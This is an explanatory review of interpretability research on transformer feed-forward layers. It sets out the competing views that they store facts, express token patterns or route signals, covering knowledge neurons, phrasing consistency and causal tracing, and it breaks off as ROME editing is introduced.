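# Do transformer feed-forward layers store knowledge or express token patterns?

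## What a feed-forward layer computes, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, often called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, then process each position separately. Feed-forward layers are less complex than attention layers (in their original form, two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function in between), but they hold most of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) put their share at two thirds in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* and noted that little research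 had examined what these layers do.

Researchers have since proposed three different accounts of what feed-forward weights do. The first is that they store facts about the world. The second is that they store patterns in which tokens the model produces, and these patterns can look like facts or grammar without being either. The third is that they mostly adjust information that attention has already brought in. The right account may differ by layer, and it affects whether researchers can learn what a model knows by inspecting its weights and whether they can correct that knowledge by changing a few of them.

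### Inside a transformer block

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that turns up constantly in this literature, the vector has 768 entries. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. No layer replaces this vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after block $i$ the stream at a given position is

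$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention layer, $m^{(i)}$ the output of the feed-forward layer, and $r^{(0)}$ the original embedding. (The notation is that of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.) Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

In the prompt "The capital of Canada is", the vector at "is" starts with no information about Canada. Only attention can bring that information in, by reading from the residual stream at an earlier position and writing to the stream at this one. A feed-forward layer has no access to other positions, so it can use information about Canada at "is" only after attention has delivered it there. Alternatively, a feed-forward layer could act earlier, at the position of "Canada", and attention could carry the result forward.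 Explaining what a feed-forward layer contributes to an answer therefore partly means identifying the position where it acts.

After the last block, the model takes the dot product of the final vector and each vocabulary token's output vector. The result is that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. Current models also rescale the stream before passing it to each layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this rescaling for the Llama family of models. The equations below omit it and the small constant terms that some models add.

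The two-thirds figure leaves out the embeddings and counts only the weights inside the blocks. If the stream has $d$ entries, attention needs four $d \times d$ matrices, or $4d^2$ weights per block. The feed-forward layer usually expands the vector to four times its width and then shrinks it again, which takes two matrices of size $d \times 4d$, or $8d^2$ weights. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 blocks, the feed-forward layers hold about 57 million of the model's 124 million weights, which is less than two thirds because the total includes the embeddings.

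### The layer as a sum over neurons

A feed-forward layer of the original kind takes a vector $x$ and computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i \, v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Each $i$ is one neuron, and GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of them in every layer. The neuron has an input vector $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$, both as long as the residual stream. The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how far the stream points in the direction of $k_i$. The function $f$ then suppresses negative results. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets them to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, while GPT-2 uses a smooth variant called GELU. The result is a single number, the activation $a_i$. The layer multiplies each neuron's $v_i$ by its activation and adds all the scaled vectors to the stream.

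Geva and colleagues call $k_i$ the key and $v_i$ the value because the formula is nearly the same as that of the older neural memory, which compares a query with a list of keys and returns a weighted sum of the corresponding values. The only difference is that the weights in a neural memory must sum to one, while those in a feed-forward layer need not. These keys and values are unrelated to the keys and values in attention, despite the shared names.

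The equation holds for any layer of this shape, even one with random weights, so everyone in the dispute accepts that feed-forward layers are key-value memories in this minimal sense. The substantive claim is about what training puts into the keys and values. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to some pattern in the text so far and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. A value can be read this way because it is in the same space as the residual stream, so its dot products with every token's output vector give a ranking of the tokens that the neuron pushes up. This works best near the end of the network. In early layers, a value may mostly serve as input for later layers, and Geva and colleagues themselves call it naive to assume that all layers share one space.

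In a small example, the stream has three entries, the layer has two neurons, $f$ is ReLU, and the input is $x = (2, 1, 0)$.

| | Key | $x \cdot k$ | Activation | Value | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Neuron 1 fires and neuron 2 does not, so the stream becomes $(2, 1, 3)$. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Ottawa" with output vector $(0, 0, 1)$ and "Toronto" with output vector $(0, 1, 0)$. Before the layer, "Ottawa" scored 0 and "Toronto" scored 1, which the softmax turns into a 27% chance of "Ottawa". Afterwards the scores are 3 and 1, and the chance is 88%. Neuron 2 would have made "Toronto" more likely, but its key did not match. A real layer does the same with thousands of neurons, hundreds of which may be active at once.

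Current models mostly use a gated version of the layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several and found that they predicted text somewhat better than the original for the same number of weights. (Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence".) One of them, SwiGLU, is the most widely adopted gated variant according to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making these layers sparser, which lists Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral among the models that use it. The output is still a sum of activations times values. Only the activation changes:

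$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_i) \times (x \cdot u_i), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Each neuron now applies two vectors to its input, a gate vector $g_i$ and a linear input vector $u_i$, so "key" no longer refers to a single vector. The layer needs three matrices instead of two, and Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to compensate.

Less obviously, a gated neuron can strongly raise or lower a token's score, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Suppose neuron 1 has the gate vector $(1, 1, 0)$ and the input vector $(0, 1, 0)$. With $x = (2, 1, 0)$, the gate product is 3, the input product is 1, and the activation is 2.86, much as before. With $x = (4, -1, 0)$, the gate product is still 3 but the input product is −1, so the activation is −2.86 and the same neuron lowers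 the score of "Ottawa". What a neuron promotes in a gated model therefore depends on the sign of its activation.

Many of the largest models divide each feed-forward layer into separate ones, called experts, and use a small router to pick a few of them for each token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys these designs. Each expert computes the same kind of sum over its neurons as an ordinary feed-forward layer.

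### Terms the argument relies on

Work on facts usually starts from a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital, Ottawa. The researcher prompts the model with the subject and relation and checks whether it supplies the object. Work on grammar uses the minimal pair, two sentences or phrases that differ in a single feature, one grammatical and one not, such as "this student" and "this students". Minimal pairs are practical because each fixes exactly one wrong alternative, whereas many wrong capitals could replace Ottawa.

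*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) draws on neuroscience to distinguish formal competence, which covers grammar, from functional competence, which covers facts. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and regularities, such as using "are" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, and it also includes reasoning and social understanding. The two depend on different brain systems in people, but whether anything similar is true inside a transformer is one of the points in dispute.

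To ablate a component is to remove its contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many texts, and see how the model's output changes. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn against setting it to zero because activations are seldom exactly zero, so a drop in performance may only mean that the rest of the network received an input unlike its usual ones. A circuit is a small part of the model, generally no more than 5% of it, that still performs a given task when the researcher ablates everything else, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is".

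A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses more than one possible cause and notes that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. These neurons complicate every position in the dispute, because there is no single answer to what such a neuron stores or selects.

### Three positions

The first position is that feed-forward layers store facts in identifiable places, and that changing the weights or activations there changes the fact. It is usually called the knowledge neuron thesis, after a term coined by Dai and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that a handful of neurons store a fact triple. This goes well beyond the conjecture of Geva and colleagues, which concerned patterns in text and the tokens that follow them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022) presents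 another version, in which facts don't have their own neurons. It treats the layer's whole second matrix as a linear associative memory, meaning a single matrix $W$ for which $Wk \approx v$ holds for many pairs of vectors. Here $k$ represents the subject, say Canada, and $v$ represents what the model associates with it, such as having Ottawa as its capital. One can still look up and overwrite a fact stored this way.

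In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns are regularities in which tokens the model produces in which contexts. They can often be described in linguistic terms, such as plural nouns, but the cases they cover don't match those that a grammatical rule or a fact would cover. Niu and colleagues do not deny that the patterns are complex, or that changing them changes the output. They argue that treating the model as a key-value memory is too simple to explain what language models can do, and that an explanation must include attention and how the layers work together.

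On the third position, feed-forward layers mostly select and route signals. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that so-called knowledge neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small strengthen or weaken signals that attention has already placed in the residual stream, and compares them to highway signs rather than warehouses. Balogh's earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), describes the combination of active neurons as choosing a path for the signal, much as a router chooses among experts. The worked example shows how hard it can be to distinguish this role from storage. If attention had already written a little "Ottawa" into the stream, so that $x = (2, 1, 1)$, neuron 1 would have fired exactly as before and raised the score from 1 to 4. Its weights are the same in both cases, yet it is natural to say that it supplied the answer in the original example and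 amplified it in this one.

The three positions differ on whether the weights hold facts, habits of token production, or controls over content that comes from elsewhere. They also differ on the relevant unit, which could be a few neurons, a whole matrix, or whatever set of neurons is active together. Finally, they differ on whether the contents count as knowledge, which depends partly on how one defines knowledge. Someone who counts reliable recall as knowledge might accept a neuron that raises the probability of "Ottawa" after "the capital of Canada is". Niu and colleagues would also want a change to that answer to carry over to the reversed sentence, which begins with the city.

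## The case for stored facts: pattern-matching keys and knowledge neurons

The evidence for the storage view begins with an experiment on text patterns rather than facts. To find out what training puts into the keys, Geva and colleagues searched a trained model's training text for the inputs that most strongly activated individual neurons. The model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each and was trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They chose ten neurons at random from each layer and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every sentence. ("I love dogs" has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing read these and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. They labelled a pattern shallow if it was a repeated word or phrase, and semantic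 if it was a shared topic.

The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the prefixes. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the sixth layer responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases". A neuron in the thirteenth layer responded to text that breaks off partway through a time range, and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows, whatever the wording. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common from layer 10 on. In a test without human readers, deleting the last token of a prefix changed a neuron's activation more than deleting the first, but the effect was weaker in the upper layers, which is consistent with the shift toward semantic patterns.

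The percentages are less reliable than they seem. Only one student read each key, a pattern needed to appear in only three of the 25 prefixes to count, and those 25 were the prefixes that activated the neuron most strongly out of roughly 100 million. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so neurons are mostly active on text that no student saw. Some of the patterns also have little to do with meaning. Most of the prefixes for one neuron in the fifth layer end in "press", whether the word refers to pushing a button or to journalists.

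The values gave a weaker result. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues compared the token that its value ranks highest with the token that came next after the neuron's top prefix. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate climbed from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. A random guess would succeed 0.0004% of the time, so the values carry some information about what follows. The matches they print are mostly set phrases, such as "part" after "in large" or "line" after "one ship of the". Single neurons seldom determine a layer's prediction. In at least 68% of examples, the token that a layer as a whole ranked highest was not the top token of any of its neurons.

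Both sides of the dispute can cite this paper in support. It calls the layers memories, and the researchers who looked for facts in them started from that idea. But the students wrote down word endings and topics, and the values predicted common continuations. This is close to what Niu and colleagues would later call token expression patterns.

### Values that promote concepts

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) examined the values without comparing them to the next token. They sampled ten values per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2 Small, listed the 30 tokens that each value promotes most, and had students look for themes shared by at least four of those tokens. This time they included random vectors with the same average and spread as the real values as a control.

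In GPT-2 the themes covered 37% of the top tokens for real values and 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55% and 23%. The control shows that people readily find themes in any list of words, but the share covered was still more than twice as large for real values. For themes of meaning in GPT-2, it was about six times as large (25% against 4%). One value promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". Another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom". Such themes appeared at every depth, including the early layers where values had not matched the next token.

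In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues also corrected their earlier suggestion that a feed-forward layer might work by vetoing the leading candidate for the next token. In a 24-layer GPT-2, tokens that lost first place were mostly overtaken by rivals rather than pushed down, except in the last few layers, where some neurons did push the leader down hard. Geva and colleagues followed tokens as they rose to first place or fell from it, and measured the push each token received from the ten most influential neurons in the layer. For tokens that took first place and kept it, the strongest upward push averaged 8.5 and the strongest downward push averaged 4.9. For tokens that lost first place, the two were nearly equal, at 4.0 and 3.6.

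If layers work by promoting words, then turning up well-chosen neurons should steer the text. Geva and colleagues tested this by fixing ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" at a high activation. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers caution that the intervention does not alter the information in the model, only how strongly the model expresses it.

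A theme such as drinks is not a fact. A neuron that promotes "tea" and "coffee" helps predict the next word in any sentence that calls for a drink, whether the sentence is true or false. To find neurons linked to a specific fact, such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin", researchers had to start from the fact and work back to the neurons.

### From a fact to its neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021; conference version 2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues studied BERT, a 12-layer Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They gave it sentences with the answer blanked out, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and estimated how much each feed-forward neuron at the blank contributed to the probability of the right word.

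Their measure is an application of integrated gradients, a general technique for dividing up credit for a network's output. Let $P(a)$ be the probability of the right answer when neuron $i$ has activation $a$, and let $\bar a_i$ be its actual activation on this prompt. The neuron's attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha .$$

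The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron's activation rises gradually from zero to its normal value. Dai and colleagues approximated it with 20 steps.

The worked example in the previous section shows why one step is not enough. Neuron 1 had an activation of 3 and raised the probability of "Ottawa" from 27% to 88%, so its attribution score is 0.61. But the probability has almost levelled off by the time the activation reaches 3, so multiplying the slope at that point by the activation gives only 0.31, about half the true effect.

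The example also shows that when only one neuron changes, the integral equals $P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$, the probability the model would lose if that neuron were set to zero. The attribution score is therefore equivalent to an ablation result, which affects how to interpret the tests that follow.

A high score on one prompt proves little, since the neuron might respond to a word or a grammatical construction in that prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore used many phrasings of each fact, from a dataset called ParaRel with 27,738 facts and about nine phrasings per relation. The procedure had four steps:

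1. Compute every neuron's score on every phrasing.
2. For each phrasing, keep the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the top one.
3. Keep only neurons that survive on most phrasings, with the bar initially at 70%.
4. Raise or lower that bar, separately for each relation, until the average fact has between two and five neurons.

The neurons that remain are the fact's knowledge neurons. There were 4.13 per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. The fourth step guarantees a small number however widely BERT spreads the information, so this count doesn't show that a handful of neurons store a fact, although people often cite it as if it did.

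### What the knowledge neurons do

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues manipulated neurons chosen only for their high activation, and this changed the probability by less than 2% in either direction.

These are relative changes, so an answer with a probability of 50% would fall to about 35% and may well still rank first. The comparison is also easy to beat. The attribution score already measures what happens when a neuron goes to zero, so zeroing neurons chosen for a high score was nearly certain to lower the probability. The result does show that the effect holds across phrasings and that a few neurons out of 36,864 account for a noticeable part of the answer's probability.

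The specificity tests are more informative, because the selection method did not guarantee their results. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two with different relations shared 0.09, so the method was not just finding neurons that matter for everything. But we can't tell from these averages whether a neuron is for Ireland's capital or for the word "Dublin". Testing that would require comparing facts that share an answer, such as the capital of Ireland and the birthplace of James Joyce.

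On sentences that Dai and colleagues collected from the web, the knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the sentence mentioned both the subject and the blanked-out answer, and close to zero when it mentioned only the subject. Here too the missing word might explain the result, because the blanks in the second group covered random other words. The individual examples are harder to explain that way. In three sentences where the missing word was "Dublin", the neurons for Ireland's capital reached 6.36 on one about a trip to the "capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on one about Ireland's most iconic destination and −0.30 on one about its famed city. So these neurons do respond to the relation, or at least to the words that usually express it, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

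Finally, Dai and colleagues tried to change BERT's answers by editing its knowledge neurons. They took each neuron's value, subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became BERT's top choice in 34.4% of cases, while the same edit to random neurons never had this effect. They called this a proof of concept, but Niu and colleagues later cited the low reliability of such edits as evidence against the knowledge-neuron thesis. Even the successful edits are ambiguous, because adding the embedding of "London" to a neuron's value makes it promote the word "London" whenever it fires. This would work equally well whether the neuron stores a fact or has only learned which word tends to follow "the capital of Ireland is".

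Erasing neurons gave cleaner results. Dai and colleagues zeroed the values of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for facts about birthplaces. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, doubled on birthplace prompts and rose by only 1.1% on the others. When they did the same for work locations, perplexity on other relations rose by 10.1%. The 20 birthplace neurons are linked by the relation, though, rather than by any particular person's birthplace.

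### Knowledge neurons in a model that knows nothing

If knowledge neurons store what a model has learned, they should be missing before training and appear during it. Ariyama (2024) checked this in a master's thesis at Tohoku University, *On the Formation of Knowledge Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, using models whose developers had released snapshots from throughout training. The models were MultiBERTs, a re-creation of BERT, and three sizes of Pythia, a family of GPT-style models, from 70 million to 410 million parameters.

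Ariyama applied the attribution method to single words (4,207 of them in MultiBERTs) instead of fact triples. A sentence might read "[blank] is considered the national sport of Cuba", with "baseball" as the answer. The neurons for "baseball" counted as knowledge neurons only if suppressing them lowered the probability of "baseball" without affecting the answers to other sentences.

In the fully trained MultiBERTs, suppressing a word's knowledge neurons most often cut that word's probability by 50% to 75% and barely affected other words. But the results were nearly the same at every snapshot from 20,000 to 2 million training steps. Even the untrained model, with random weights, had hundreds of neurons per word that met the definition, compared with about a dozen in later snapshots. Pythia's neurons changed in the wrong direction, from selective early in training to mostly unselective by the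 end.

The early MultiBERTs snapshots are weaker evidence against knowledge neurons than they seem, since a model can learn a good deal about common words in 20,000 steps. The untrained model is a more serious problem because it has learned nothing. Its result is probably due in part to the method's threshold, which keeps every neuron that scores at least a fifth as high as the best one. The method therefore returns some neurons even when all the scores are tiny, and random weights are likely to give many neurons similar scores. Ariyama also measured relative changes, and an untrained model gives the right word almost no probability to begin with, so even halving that probability is a tiny absolute change. A defender of knowledge neurons could add that the fall from hundreds of neurons to a dozen suggests that training concentrates something.

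Even if that defence is right about the neurons, the definition is still flawed, because a model that knows nothing can pass the test. Passing it therefore cannot by itself show that a trained model stores knowledge, and studies using the method need the untrained model as a baseline. Ariyama suggests that "word neurons" would be a more accurate name, because the method looks only at the probability of a word. Some of the neurons found in the original BERT fit that name well. One was a knowledge neuron for "afternoon", "evening", "midday" and "tenth", which are all related to time. Another was a knowledge neuron for "blowing", "getting", "judging", "passing" and "offspring", which have only the ending "-ing" in common.

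Balogh's replication in GPT-2 Small raises a separate doubt, about whether such neurons supply an answer or only amplify it.

### Facts with backup neurons

Other researchers accepted the method and used it to study why suppressing a fact's neurons often has so little effect. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) found pairs of neurons where suppressing either one hardly affects the answer, but suppressing both sharply lowers its probability. They called these degenerate knowledge neurons, borrowing a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. Each neuron also contributes to other facts, unlike a plain spare, so deleting one that seems superfluous for Tanzania's capital may damage something else. The pairs appeared in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in two multilingual models, which rules out the explanation that they are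 just copies of the fact in different languages.

Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs because the number of possible groups doubles with every neuron added. Two years later, in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons into clusters of any size. They treated neurons as close together when the weights connecting them are large, and kept the clusters that could express the fact on their own. In GPT-2 and Llama 2, the answer lost less than 20% of its probability as long as at least one cluster remained active. Suppressing the last one raised the loss to between 40% and 60%. Part of this increase comes from selecting clusters that could express the fact alone, but other clustering methods generally produced a smaller increase.

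They also fine-tuned both models on new facts and recorded which neurons changed most. These neurons overlapped by about 80% with the degenerate neurons for older versions of the same facts. The overlap with knowledge neurons in general was 61% in GPT-2 and 52% in Llama 2, and the overlap with random neurons was at most about 3%. This is some of the better evidence for the method because it comes from the changes made by training and does not depend on suppressing neurons.

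When ablating a neuron has no effect, the neuron may be irrelevant, or a backup neuron may have compensated for its loss. Backups help explain why ablations have only modest effects if facts are stored in neurons, but they also make the storage view harder to refute, because one can always propose another backup that nobody has found. A fact spread over several overlapping groups of neurons, each of which also serves other facts, is very different from an entry that one can look up and overwrite.

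The 2023 paper gives more direct evidence for storage. Chen and colleagues identified the knowledge neurons for a fact in English and in Chinese and kept those common to both. Suppressing or amplifying these shared neurons affected the fact in both languages. The two versions share almost no tokens, so this is hard to explain if a neuron has learned only one string of words. However, the benefit of using shared neurons varied greatly between the languages, as measured by a score that compares the effect on the target fact with the effect on an unrelated one. On the Chinese data, the shared neurons scored about three times as high as neurons found in English. On the English data, they scored only 6% to 10% higher than neurons found in Chinese, and manipulating each language's neurons in turn worked better still.

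### Neurons that depend on the wording

The hardest blow to the idea of a fixed set of neurons per fact came from the same group. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, went back to the third step of the original procedure, which keeps the neurons that different phrasings share. Dai and colleagues had assumed that phrasings of one fact would share its knowledge neurons. *Knowledge Localization* measured how many they share. For each fact, its consistency score is

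$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one phrasing}}{\text{neurons found for any phrasing}} .$$

Suppose three phrasings of a fact yield the neurons {A, B}, {A, C} and {D, E}. Of these five neurons, only A appears more than once, so the score is 0.2. If the fact had a fixed set of neurons, the score would be close to 1.

Chen and colleagues used three localisation methods and a fixed cut-off to sort the facts in ParaRel into consistent and inconsistent ones. The share of facts that were inconsistent under all three methods was 42% in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and 77% in Llama 3 (8 billion). Inconsistent facts had average scores of about 0.03. Consistent facts averaged only 0.16 to 0.25, so even for these, most neurons belonged to a single phrasing.

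Noise in the localisation methods might explain the inconsistency. The three methods agree, but this does little to rule out noise, since all are variants of integrated gradients and could share the same faults. Interventions give better evidence. Chen and colleagues erased the neurons they had found with one phrasing and checked whether the change carried over to the others. In Llama 3, this carry-over scored 0.30 out of 1 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing at once raised the second score to 0.40, but it doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. The neurons for one phrasing therefore seem to matter mainly for that phrasing.

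This undermines studies that use knowledge neurons to measure recall. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), for example, tracks whether a model recalls a fact in the middle of a reasoning problem by monitoring the neurons that represent it. The study assumes that the same neurons represent the fact in a direct question and in a longer problem. If the neurons change with the wording, low activation may mean only that the model recalled the fact in another way.

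Chen and colleagues kept the thesis but proposed replacing knowledge localisation with what they call query localisation, which has two parts. Neurons belong to a query, meaning a particular way of asking, and attention selects which of them to use. To test the second part, they suppressed attention at the highest-scoring positions. Activations fell sharply in the neurons for the current query but hardly changed in those for other phrasings of the same fact. Weakening attention at these positions harmed the answer much more than strengthening it helped. Chen and colleagues conclude that attention selects knowledge but does not store it.

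They then used the idea to choose neurons for editing. Their new score rewards a neuron for a high average score across phrasings and penalises it for varying between them:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \beta_1 \mu - \beta_2 \sigma ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and the two $\beta$s are adjustable weights. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the neurons chosen this way carried over to other phrasings with a score of 0.30, up from 0.04, and raised perplexity by 9% instead of 105%. This is a real improvement, but the success score on the original question stayed at 0.34. The repair makes the edits spread better without making them work more often.

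If the neurons differ depending on how one asks for the capital of Ireland, they hold something closer to a response to particular wording than a fact about Ireland. Someone who thinks the layers express token patterns could therefore accept nearly every measurement in the paper. The storage view then rests on the minority of facts whose neurons do overlap, and on the possibility that different phrasings reach different backup copies of the same fact. Chen and colleagues speculate that the consistent facts may be the ones a model has mastered best, but nobody in this line of work has yet shown this.

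### From neurons to features

The experiments that began this line of work are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of GPT-2's neurons as early as 2023, so graduate students no longer need to interpret neurons by hand. The idea that each fact is stored in a fixed handful of neurons also fails as a general account, because rephrasing the question can change which neurons are involved. Researchers still look for such neurons, and *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process images as well as text.

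The larger change is in the unit of analysis. In 2024, Chen and colleagues still defended the neuron as the most natural unit to study. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) attributed the poor results of earlier work to polysemantic neurons and switched to features. A feature is a direction in activation space, usually involving many neurons. Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active directions. Chen, Cao and colleagues report that features affect a model's factual answers more strongly than neurons do, distinguish better between related and unrelated facts, and are more effective for erasing private information.

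Switching from neurons to features resolves the objection that one neuron is involved in many facts, but not Ariyama's objection, because a feature that raises the probability of "Dublin" may still be a feature for a word.

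## The case for stored facts: tracing and rewriting a fact in the middle layers

Dai and colleagues looked for a fact at the blank where the answer belongs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues examined every position in the sentence and found the most surprising effects at the end of the subject's name, several words before the answer. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve what the model associates with a subject while the model processes that name. They then tried to rewrite individual facts in those layers. This is a more demanding test than turning neurons up or down, because a rewritten fact should still hold when the prompt is rephrased, and other facts should not change.

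### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, damages the input and then checks which internal state repairs the answer. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The method needs three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves the residual stream at every position after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise is three times as large as the normal variation between embeddings, so the model largely loses track of what the subject is.
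3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one saved clean vector back at one position and layer. The model computes everything after that as usual. This run is repeated for every position and layer.

Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run and $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the noise, and the indirect effect of the clean vector $r_t^{(l)}$ at position $t$ after layer $l$, are

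$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } r_t^{(l)}}(o) - P_*(o).$$

Meng and colleagues averaged these over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring vectors at either of two sites recovered much of the loss. The late site is at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, as expected, since the model's prediction is computed from there. The early site is at the last token of the subject ("Needle") in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector there, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise removed.

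Restoring feed-forward and attention outputs separately tests which kind of layer was responsible. At the early site, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the late site. These figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once, about a fifth of the network, because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. Tracing can therefore locate the effect only to a range of layers.

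Another objection is that restoring the clean vector at "Needle" gives the model the subject's identity, which the noise had hidden, and this might be all it needs to work out "Seattle" later. Meng and colleagues partly answered this by restoring a vector while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such change. So the answer depends on something the middle feed-forward layers do to the subject's name. They may be recalling properties of the Space Needle or combining "Space" and "Needle" into a single name, and tracing can't show which.

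Some individual cases also differ from the average. When the model predicted the developer of Windows Media Player, the token that mattered most was "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was "Madame". This last prediction looks more like a guess from a French title than a memory of a particular woman.

Tracing also gives different results from integrated gradients, the method used to find knowledge neurons. When Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the same prompts, the high scores were scattered, and neither the last subject token nor the middle layers stood out.

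Tracing has given similar results in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied it to Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words step by step instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early feed-forward site and a late attention site, though the early one was weaker and more diffuse in the diffusion models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports both sites in every language model it tested, but only the late site in LLaVA-style models, which combine a language model with image input.

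Qwen is a partial exception. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the usual pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the early attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward layers. Park and Jo found that early attention also contributed in a larger Qwen model, but only in a secondary role. Early attention could be combining the parts of the subject's name, in which case its contribution would be weak evidence of where the fact is stored.

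### Deriving an edit

Meng and colleagues proposed, based on the traces, that each middle feed-forward layer receives a representation of the subject and outputs some of its properties. The outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the total to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well. If so, changing one layer should be enough to change a fact, and they designed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test this.

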